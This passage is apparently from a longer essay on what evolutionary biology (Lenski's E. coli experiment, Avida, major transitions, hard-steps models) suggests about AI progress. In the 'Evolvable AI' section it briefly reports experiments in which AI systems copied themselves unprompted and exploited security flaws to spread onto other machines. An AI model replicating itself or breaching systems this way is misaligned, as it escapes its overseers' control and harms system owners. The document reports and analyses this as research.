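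A slowing curve is weak evidence for diminishing returns, because other mechanisms produce the same curve. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, simulated several of them and found that the fitness data could barely distinguish between them. In one, which involves no epistasis, the population gradually uses up a finite stock of useful mutations. Mutation counts were more informative. By generation 40,000 a typical cell had about 60 mutations, and Good and Desai calculated that fewer than 30 could be neutral. Useful mutations had therefore kept spreading long after the fitness gains slowed. The combined data fitted an early burst of diminishing returns, followed by a long period in which the supply of useful mutations stayed about the same.

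Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, measured the supply of beneficial mutations directly. They inserted extra DNA into every gene, one at a time, in bacteria from different points across 50,000 generations. The share of harmful insertions hardly changed, but strongly beneficial ones became much rarer.

Diminishing returns are common in such experiments but not universal. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* reviews cases of the opposite, where a mutation helps more in a fitter carrier. The measurements are also open to doubt, because Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that switching between common definitions of fitness can make epistasis appear or disappear in the same data.

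### The resemblance to AI scaling laws

AI scaling laws are power laws too, but this is almost no evidence that training and bacterial evolution slow down for the same reason, or that AI has no ceiling because the bacteria seem to have none. Several mechanisms can produce the same curve even within a single experiment, so a similar curve in a completely different system could easily have a different cause. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* derives diminishing returns from a very general model of a trait that many genes affect, so one would expect gains to slow in this way in a wide range of systems.

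The curves also describe different quantities, relative growth rate for the bacteria and prediction error for the networks, so their exponents can't be compared. The bacterial curve follows populations of roughly constant size through time, and its formula has no upper limit. A scaling law compares separately trained networks that used different amounts of computation, and its error falls towards a floor, E.

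The biggest difference is the task. Lenski's bacteria have lived on the same sugar in the same kind of flask since 1988. A language model trains on a large sample of what people have written, and its developers can add new kinds of data.

When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted the curve with a ceiling to early stretches of their data, such as the first 20,000 generations, it consistently underestimated later improvement. A slowing curve can look as if it is about to flatten when it still has a long way to rise. Anyone who infers a ceiling from slowing AI progress could be making the same mistake, though we can't determine from the bacterial data whether they are.

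### The citrate innovation

The fitted curves leave out the largest change in the experiment, when one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The growth medium follows a recipe from 1950 and contains about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. Some cells gained this ability after about 31,500 generations. By generation 33,000 their descendants dominated the flask, which had become visibly cloudier. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other population had evolved the ability after another 20 years. Lenski and colleagues excluded the citrate users from their fitness curves because the standard test does not work on them. A trend in how well bacteria compete for glucose could not have predicted that they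 would start to use another food source.

The ancestor already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene stayed off when oxygen was present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed the second copy of the gene next to a switch that oxygen does not turn off. Cells with this duplication could use only a little of the citrate. A later mutation activated another transport protein, which helped their descendants use all of it.

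Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's laboratory, wanted to know why this had taken so long. If the duplication was simply very rare, it should have been equally likely at any time, but if it depended on earlier mutations, it should have become more likely as they accumulated. Blount revived frozen cells from different dates and let them evolve again. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later samples were significantly more likely to produce citrate users. At least one mutation before generation 20,000 had therefore made citrate use more likely to evolve.

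Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, built the effect of the duplication into the ancestor and into 23 strains from later in the population's history. It probably raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1 percent. It lowered fitness in 11 of the 23 later strains, and by more than 20 percent in five of those.

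Leon and colleagues think competition blocked citrate use at first. Early in the experiment, a cell with a 1 percent advantage from citrate would have lost to cells whose mutations gave much larger gains on glucose. Some of those glucose mutations then made the citrate step harmful. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had removed the harm and adaptation to glucose had slowed. Selection for quick gains had kept the bacteria from a better option for thousands of generations, which is a limit of the search.

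Other researchers obtained bacteria that could use citrate much sooner by changing the experimental conditions. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes the resulting dispute over what the long wait means. Two of these researchers, Minnich and Hovde, object that Lenski's experiment gives a misleading impression of how much the innovation depended on history. The two sets of results are compatible if the waiting time depended heavily on how strongly the conditions favoured citrate use. Likewise, intelligence may have taken a long time to evolve because natural selection for it was weak or indirect, so the wait does not directly measure how hard intelligence is to build.

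### Stepping stones in Avida

In software, researchers can choose which intermediate steps to reward. Avida is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. For *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started populations from a program that could copy itself but not do any logic. The hardest function they rewarded, called "equals", compares two strings of bits and reports the positions where they match. It requires many instructions to work together, and programs that performed it received a large bonus of processor time.

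Fifty populations received a bonus for performing "equals" and smaller bonuses for eight simpler logic functions, and "equals" evolved in 23 of them. Another 50 populations received a bonus only for "equals", and it evolved in none of them.

No particular simpler function was essential, and the successful populations evolved "equals" by different routes. The first programs that could perform "equals" differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they relied on many older mutations that had spread for other reasons. Some of those older mutations had been harmful when they first appeared.

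When only the finished function earned a reward, a program that was nearly right did no better than a useless one, as with the hidden switches in the parity problem. Rewarding simpler functions as well allowed selection to favor programs that had made partial progress. Avida therefore supports the idea that blind search can produce complex abilities when useful intermediate stages exist. It cannot show that intelligence had such stages, because the researchers chose a target they knew programs could build from simpler functions.

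AI developers who start a model on easy problems also supply stepping stones. When nobody knows how to break a task down, their situation is more like that of the 50 populations that failed.

### Language models as a source of variation

The most literal way to apply evolution to a neural network is to mutate its parameters. In evolution strategies, a programmer makes several copies of a model, adds small random changes to each, scores them all on a task, and shifts the original towards the copies that scored well. Researchers widely believed that this could not work for large language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to adjust every parameter in models with billions of parameters, with only 30 mutated copies per round. On several measures, the method outperformed established forms of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding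 good answers. For example, it coped better with rewards that arrive only after many steps.

Random mutation may have worked here, despite being less efficient than a calculated gradient, because gradient descent had already trained these models on text. The new task may therefore have depended on relatively few of the billions of directions available. Reinforcement learning is also easier to compete with than ordinary training on text, because it too learns from a score for a whole answer. The result does not suggest that anyone could train a language model from scratch by random mutation at a reasonable cost.

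AlphaEvolve evolves programs instead of parameters. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A person provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. The system picks earlier programs from its database and includes them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
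4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the best correct ones enter the database.

The system also preserves variety, for example by dividing the population into "islands" that evolve partly separately. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a 1969 method needed 49. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. The approach does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

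The Darwin Gödel Machine applies selection to AI agents. Its name refers to a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely feasible, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. Each agent is a language model plus the code that lets it use tools and edit files. The agent rewrites that code, the system tests the new version on programming tasks, and versions that still work join an archive of possible parents. In the experiments, this raised the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 20 to 50 percent without changing the language model.

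The best agent's ancestors included versions that scored worse than their own parents. A process that kept only the current best would have discarded them. The archive keeps such versions available, while a natural population usually loses a variant permanently once it dies out.

Later systems let more of the process improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a potential parent by how its whole line of descendants performs, which amounts to deliberate selection for evolvability. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience across lineages. The original Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

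These systems avoid several limits of natural selection. A language model can change many parts of a program together, use methods it learned from human code, and respond to the error message from the last attempt. Because much of that knowledge came from people, the systems' success shows less about evolution. The hundredfold rise in mutation rates in Lenski's flasks brought only small gains because the additional changes were still random, while a language model proposes better changes.

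All of them still need a way to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards before the system reliably moved towards valid solutions. Testing also takes time. The system can try tens of thousands of candidate programs in a day if each runs in a second, but a single test of a new way to train a large model may take weeks, however quickly a language model can suggest other methods to try.

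## Major transitions in the history of life

Over the history of life, cells that once lived independently became parts of animals and plants, and some insects became sterile workers in colonies. Biologists call the largest changes of this kind major transitions. After 82,500 generations, Lenski's bacteria are still single cells that divide on their own, but the changes in other lineages happened over far longer periods. Major transitions can be used to argue that AI will advance in unexpected leaps, or that it will stall for a long time between leaps.

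### What changes in a major transition

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they do. Yet animals are more complex than single cells, and cells with a nucleus are more complex than bacteria. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith suggested that a small number of reorganisations produced these increases. In most of them, units that could once reproduce alone could afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Other reorganisations changed how organisms store information and pass it on.

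The original list had eight transitions. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, reduced it to seven. He dropped sex, which he now treated as part of the origin of complex cells, and added plastids, the structures in plant and algal cells that capture sunlight. The dates below are approximate, and the earliest and latest are especially uncertain.

| Transition | Approximate date | What changed |
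|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to protocells | Before 3.5 billion years ago | Molecules in one compartment share its fate, so selection acts on the compartment |
| Protocells to bacteria and archaea | By 3.5 billion years ago | A genetic code lets genes specify proteins, and DNA stores the information |
| Simple cells to complex cells | By 1.6 billion years ago | Two independent organisms become one that reproduces as a unit |
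| Complex cells to cells with plastids | By 1 billion years ago | A complex cell and a photosynthetic bacterium reproduce together |
| Single cells to multicellular organisms | Red algae by 1 billion years ago, animals by 575 million | Selection acts on bodies, and each type of cell passes on its pattern of gene activity |
| Solitary animals to colonies with sterile workers | More than 100 million years ago | Most members help a few others breed, so selection acts largely on colonies |
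| Animal societies to societies with language | Probably more than 100,000 years ago | People pass on ideas by speech, as well as genes |

Selection among the parts tends to work against such mergers, because a part that copies itself at the others' expense spreads faster. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved some of the products to a fresh tube. According to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* (Koonin, 2016), the molecules eventually lost every gene for making protein and kept only the signals that the enzyme recognises. Compartments can stop such molecules from taking over. A compartment filled with them is outcompeted by its neighbours, so selection between compartments favours molecules that cooperate. Later transitions needed their own controls on the parts, and cancer occurs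 when those controls fail in an animal.

### How complex cells arose

The cells of animals, plants and fungi descend from a partnership between two simple cells, an archaeon and a bacterium. Biologists disagree about how it began, but the two probably exchanged nutrients before the bacterium came to live inside its partner. Pieces of the bacterium's DNA then moved into the host's genome. Once the host could make a protein from its own copy of a gene, the bacterium could lose the original without harm. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Human mitochondria still have genes for only 13 proteins and depend on genes in the cell's nucleus for more than a thousand others, so they can no longer live alone.

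Koonin argues that the nucleus began as a defence against parasitic DNA brought in by the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. This DNA copied itself into the host's genes, so the cell had to cut the extra stretches out of each gene's RNA copy before using it to make a protein. A nucleus keeps the protein-making machinery away from RNA that still contains them. Complex cells typically have about 1,000 times the volume of a bacterium, and their genomes can grow much larger.

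The transition to complex cells changed what could evolve, but its most impressive results took a very long time to appear. Animals appeared about a billion years after the oldest fossils of complex cells, and the transition did not happen because it would one day be useful to them.

### Transitions in nervous systems

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, apply the same idea to brains. Earlier writers had mostly picked out striking new abilities, such as imagination or language. Barron and colleagues look instead for changes in how information flows through a nervous system, and propose five types:

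1. Decentralised: in a hydra or jellyfish, a net of nerves connects sensors to nearby muscles, with no brain.
2. Centralised: in a flatworm, a brain combines information from the senses and sends commands to the body, mostly in one direction.
3. Recurrent: in an insect, signals loop back through the brain, so it can hold information for a while and connect events that happen at different times.
4. Laminated: in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, many loops process the same information in parallel, and learning can change its route.
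5. Reflective: in humans, the brain can represent its own way of doing a task and change it.

Barron and colleagues think that ordinary pressure for efficiency drove these changes. A loop can reuse the same neurons for several steps, where a one-way network would need extra layers and the energy to run them. A lineage with the new design may have had no new abilities at first, but its descendants could evolve abilities that the old design could not support.

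The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is a fairly close parallel in AI. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate text. It could process all the words of a passage at once during training, which made much larger training runs practical. Its designers were not trying to build a system that could write software or prove theorems.

AI does not have to pass through the five types in order, though. Barron and colleagues note that ordinary computers already let a program modify its own code, which is a form of reflection. They describe their transitions as cumulative but not progressive. A nematode survives damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex brain, and a honeybee needs only a few short flights to learn its way around.

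### Leaps and stalls

The case for unexpected leaps is that a long record of small improvements may be a poor guide to what follows a reorganisation. Someone who had watched bacteria for two billion years would have had no reason to predict an elephant. Similarly, a scaling law measured on one kind of AI system may underestimate the capabilities of a system organised differently. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* proposes a mathematical theory in which major transitions are phase transitions, like water freezing, but so is the spread of a single useful mutation, on a much smaller scale. The theory therefore does not imply that AI has a large leap ahead.

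The argument that progress can stall draws on the same two billion years. Simple cells were enormously abundant throughout that time, and only one partnership led to all the complex cells alive today. AI capabilities might similarly reach the limit of current designs and stay there for a long time until researchers find a rare new one.

This argument is much stronger for some transitions than for others. Multicellular organisms evolved at least three times, and microbes have evolved simple multicellular life cycles in the laboratory. The long waits may also have had an external cause. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that complex cells and animals could not have arisen until Earth's surface environment became suitable for them. Neural networks had a similar but milder delay. Researchers knew how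 to train them with backpropagation in the 1980s, but they became dominant only in the 2010s, when there was enough computation and data.

Even where a transition was improbable, much of the difficulty came from evolution's way of searching, because every intermediate stage of a merger had to survive. Engineers can join two finished systems directly, without waiting for them to become dependent on each other. For example, AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined neural networks with an older method of searching through possible moves.

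Both arguments also rely on a list that biologists made in hindsight. Treating seven events from four billion years as the ones that matter makes the time between them look like stasis, whatever happened in it. For example, bacteria evolved photosynthesis and filled the air with oxygen before complex cells appeared. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the 1995 list with Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution and with another list by Koonin. Lane includes sight and warm blood, Koonin includes viruses, and the origin of complex cells is the only event named directly in all three lists.

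Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, notes that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry admitted their list was somewhat arbitrary. Herron would count only changes that create a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning units that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. This rule adds events that most lists leave out, such as some close partnerships between species, so the sample is larger and transitions look less rare. It excludes the genetic code and also language, which is the only transition that involved human intelligence and the one that arguments about AI most often use.

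A more basic problem is that major transitions do not measure capability. Complex cells did not outperform bacteria at everything, and bacteria still thrive. Nobody has a scale for comparing the gain from the first nucleus with the gain from the first ant colony, so the record provides no estimate of how large a leap in AI would be or how long a stall would last. It does show that a trend measured within one kind of organisation need not continue after that organisation changes, which is a reason to widen the error bars on AI forecasts in both directions.

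### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson uses a shorter list, with a growth rate for each entry, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which collects his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might advance. Hanson estimated in 2000 that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years and the industrial economy every 6.3 years. Each growth rate was about 140 to 250 times the previous one. Another speed-up of similar size would make the world economy double every one to two weeks.

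This figure is sensitive to the starting doubling time. At 3 percent growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double, and the same ratios then give five to eight weeks. The figure also rests on only three ratios, and the quantity that doubles changes from brain size to population to economic output. Economic output also differs from capability, since an economy can double by making more of what it already makes.

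Hanson did not expect one AI project to leave everyone else behind. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built tools to build better tools. The team produced the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributed this to most tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community.

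Yudkowsky replied that animal brains, human brains, farming and industry were "the wrong list", because farming sets too low a standard. He preferred the origin of life and the human brain as precedents, each of which ended with one lineage dominating the world. Hanson accepted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but thought farming and industry were less one-sided because information leaked between competitors.

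Yudkowsky objects more broadly that the choice of reference class determines the answer. If AI resembles farming and industry, one would expect much faster growth spread across many groups, but if it resembles the first replicating molecule, one would expect a single winner. Someone who thinks AI is another industrial technology could choose electricity and the computer, after which growth stayed at a few percent a year. The series can't show which class AI belongs to, because that depends on facts about AI, such as how much of its own development it can do and how quickly rivals can copy an advance.

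### Evolvable AI

Szathmáry now thinks that AI could itself bring about a major transition. In an April 2026 paper in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe two ways such systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and the ones that copy themselves best become more common.

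*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons to expect such evolution to be fast: AI systems could inherit what their predecessors learned, and they could improve by design without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that an AI could find useful code elsewhere and incorporate it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) considers agents that decide where to search for improvements.

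In the breeder scenario, most of these advantages are already part of AI development. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are examples of breeding. The philosopher Maarten Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents reproduce, and that none of them reproduces on its own in the wild.

The ecosystem scenario would remove the human tests, but it would not necessarily produce more capable systems. Selection would favour whatever spreads, and in Spiegelman's test tubes that was a molecule that had lost most of its length. A small program that runs on any laptop might spread much further than a large model that needs a rack of specialised chips. The small program could still do a lot of damage. The HUN-REN Centre gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

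In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues suggest that human-level AI may be a less important milestone than the point at which evolvable AI is complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity. Beyond that point, capability gains might no longer depend on human designers. But bacteria have been evolving for more than three billion years and most are still simple, so the ability to evolve does not guarantee a steady rise in complexity. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings still lacks measurable thresholds, which makes it hard to tell when a system has moved from one to the other.

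The two sides disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. They agree that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, and advise restraint about any timescale. For evolution to begin, the copies would also have to differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread. Forecasts of capabilities depend less on the speed of copying than on how often a random or self-chosen change is an improvement, which the copying experiments do not measure.

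### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could undergo a major transition, becoming so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists some early signs, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partner and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

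Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three possible evolutionary relationships between humans and AI. AI systems might persist and shape human evolution without reproducing, as current language models do when developers retrain and update them. They might form reproducing lineages of their own and enter a partnership with humans, as the ancestor of mitochondria did with its host. Or each child might inherit an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, so that families and their AI would reproduce together. Rainey thinks only the second and third could create a new evolutionary individual, and calls the whole analysis speculative.

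Selection on families and their AI would be far slower than AI development. A combination of family and AI that led to 1 percent more children would take thousands of years to become common, and developers would have replaced the AI many times by then. Rainey also considers businesses, which could change faster. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system, recruit new staff and start a similar company. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, which might not be the ones with the most capable AI.

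The history of complex cells also shows that not every partner in a merger gains abilities. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey suggests that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they created AI. Humans and AI together might still accomplish more than either could alone, but Rainey's theory concerns reproduction and inheritance and does not predict how much more. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that humans and AI could become a single unit of selection without becoming a single mind.

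## The timing of the steps to intelligence, and the bias of being here to ask

Anyone who looks back will find that the major transitions leading to their own species happened, however unlikely those transitions were. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved have anyone to collect evidence. It is a serious objection to the feasibility argument, which treats the evolution of human minds as a sign that intelligence is not too hard to produce.

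Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead all the way from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce an intelligent species. Under "Hard Intelligence", there is no such path, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces an intelligent species, by luck. Either way, everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth is no reason to prefer the first hypothesis.

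The bias does not affect every trait. In the talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth suggests that it is fairly easy. Intelligence is different because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where it evolved, however hard that was.

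To get around the bias, researchers need facts that observers were not bound to find. One kind is that an ability evolved several times, since observers need only one lineage to have it. Another is timing, because observers were bound to find that intelligence evolved, but not that it took four billion years.

### Carter's hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed a coincidence between two timescales that should have nothing to do with each other. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in total. Carter considered three possibilities for how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers:

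1. It takes far less time than a planet has. Observers would then usually appear early, and humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth.
2. It takes about as long as a planet has. This would be a surprising coincidence, because the typical time could be anything from millions of years to many trillions.
3. It takes far longer than a planet has. Most planets then never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them before time runs out.

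Carter chose the third possibility. His choice depends on starting with almost no idea of the typical time, because only then does the second possibility cover such a small part of the range.

Carter proposed that the typical time was so long because intelligence required one or more hard steps. A hard step is a necessary event so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. All other steps are easy and happen quickly by comparison. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, sets out the arithmetic, which goes roughly like this:

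1. A planet stays habitable for a time T. A hard step with a much longer expected wait, τ, has a chance of about T/τ of happening in that time.
2. If n hard steps could happen in any order, the chance of completing them all would be the product of these fractions, Tⁿ/(τ₁·τ₂·…·τₙ).
3. If each step has to wait for the one before, only one of the n! possible orders counts, so the chance is Tⁿ/(n!·τ₁·τ₂·…·τₙ). Either way, it is proportional to Tⁿ.
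4. T is so short compared with τ that a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment within it. On the planets that succeed, the dates of the steps are therefore like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 gaps, including one before the first step and one after the last, and each gap has the same average length, T/(n + 1).

Suppose there are two hard steps, with expected waits of 100 billion and 1,000 billion years, on planets that stay habitable for 5.5 billion years. A planet's chance of completing both steps in time is 5.5²/(2 × 100 × 1,000), or about 1 in 6,600. On the planets that succeed, the steps happen after an average of 1.8 and 3.7 billion years. If the second step were a thousand times harder, only 1 planet in 6.6 million would succeed, but the average dates would be the same.

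Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from Hanson in which a person has to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Everyone who tries gets one hour in total, and we hear only about those who succeed. In one successful attempt, the three longest times were 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. We can't tell from these times which lock was expected to take 1 hour and which 100, and a lock with an expected time of a million years would have taken about as long in a successful attempt.

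### What Earth's dates imply

The time left after the last hard step gives an estimate of how many hard steps there were. On average, n hard steps divide the habitable time T into n + 1 equal gaps. When Carter first made the argument, the Earth seemed to have 5 billion of its 10 billion habitable years left, so one hard step fitted best. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make the Earth too hot for complex life in only about 1 billion years. With T at 5.5 billion years and a final gap of 1 billion, n + 1 is 5.5, so the best estimate is four or five steps. In a 2007 paper, Carter used a slightly longer window and a list of fossil dates, and settled on five or six.

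Mills and colleagues cite estimates of the remaining time ranging from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. At 1.9 billion, the same calculation gives only two or three hard steps. Graham, Halevy and Abbot point out in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) that a longer future implies proportionally fewer hard steps, but that even one could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

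We also can't determine the number of hard steps precisely from a single planet. In Carter's model, the chance that a successful planet finishes the steps within a given fraction of its habitable time is that fraction to the power n, where n is the number of hard steps. Humans arrived about 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable time. With one hard step, 80 percent of successful planets would finish at least that early. The share falls to about 21 percent with seven steps, about 7 percent with twelve, and about one in five billion with a hundred.

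The dates therefore fit any small number of hard steps and rule out a long chain of them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that ordinary evolution must have been enough to carry life forward between a few lucky events. This helps the feasibility argument by answering the objection that evolution on Earth depended on hundreds of improbable improvements in a row.

They also conclude that probably no more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If there were five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the chance that the last two fell within 6 million years of each other is about 0.5 percent.

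The average gap between earlier steps is close to what the model predicts, but the steps are more evenly spaced than it implies. The five most popular candidates in the survey by Mills and colleagues are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the model predicts about 0.93 billion. The model spaces steps like points dropped at random on a line, which are usually quite uneven. With five hard steps, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion years for each gap, but the standard deviation of the actual gaps is only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Perhaps the people who drew up the lists preferred well-spaced milestones.

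Hard steps could also have been less evenly spaced than Carter assumed. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, found that if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps tend to bunch towards the present. The past 500 million years might then contain hard steps that nobody has listed, so we can be less confident in the limit of one recent hard step.

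### How improbable each step was

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, did the reverse, fixing a list of steps and estimating how long each would be expected to take. Their longest list had four: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language. They used Bayesian statistics, which start with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and adjust it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. There were three stages:

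1. They treated every order of magnitude for each expected wait as equally likely, from about five minutes, the time a fast bacterium might take to divide, up to 10¹⁹ years.
2. They calculated how well each combination of waits predicted the actual dates of the steps.
3. They divided the result by the chance that all the steps would finish while the Earth was habitable, because nobody would be around to record a failure.

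The third stage corrects for observation selection. Without this correction, extremely long expected waits would fit the data badly, because the steps would almost certainly not have happened at all. The correction keeps the fit from getting worse once the waits are long enough. The dates can rule out expected waits much shorter than the actual gaps, but they cannot distinguish a wait of a trillion years from one a million times longer.

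With all four steps included, accounting for the dates reduced the probability that the waits were short enough to give the Earth more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence from 18 percent to 0.03 percent. The final probability that the Earth's chance was below one in a trillion was nearly 99 percent.

The drop from 18 percent comes from the dates, but the extremely small chances come mostly from the prior. All very long waits fit the dates about equally well, so the more of them the prior allows, the rarer intelligence appears. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit on these waits is arbitrary. If the limit were about 4 billion years for each of the four steps, there would be a 50 percent probability, after accounting for the dates, that Earth's chance of producing intelligence was better than 10 percent.

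They consider such a low limit unreasonable because some steps may have needed many unlikely conditions at once. If a step needs 50 independent conditions to hold together, and each holds half the time, about one random attempt in 10¹⁵ succeeds. This calculation assumes that meeting only some of the conditions brings no benefit, as in the Avida runs that rewarded only "equals". Nobody knows whether this was true of the origin of complex cells.

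Some discoveries would overturn the result. A second, independent origin of life would show that life does not need extraordinary luck. Multicellular life arose many times independently, which already shows that it does not need such luck. Older fossils would be weaker evidence against the result, because even if complex cells had existed 3 billion years ago, the dates would still allow an expected wait of more than a trillion years.

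Red dwarfs are small stars that can last about a trillion years. In the model, the chance of completing n hard steps rises as the nth power of the time available, so habitable planets around red dwarfs should produce between ten thousand and ten billion times as many observers as planets like Earth. Yet humans live on a planet that orbits the Sun, which is not a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something, perhaps stellar flares, makes planets around red dwarfs much less suitable for complex life.

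### Whether the environment set the pace

All these calculations assume that a step has the same chance of happening in any year once the previous step is complete. Mills and colleagues think this assumption is wrong and that there may have been no hard steps. The air held almost no oxygen until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago and did not stabilise near its present level until about 400 million years ago. Long-term human settlement requires roughly 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and open fires require about 88 percent. On these figures, the Earth has been suitable for people for only the last 9 percent of its history.

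This removes Carter's coincidence. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, humans arrived less than a third of the way through it. A hard step isn't needed to explain that timing, though there may still have been one.

The five candidate steps each seem to have happened only once, which might suggest that they were hard. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first lineage to succeed may have filled the available niches and kept later ones out, or other lineages may have succeeded and then died out without leaving a recognisable trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of themselves only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species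 of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived a billion years ago, we would probably know nothing about them.

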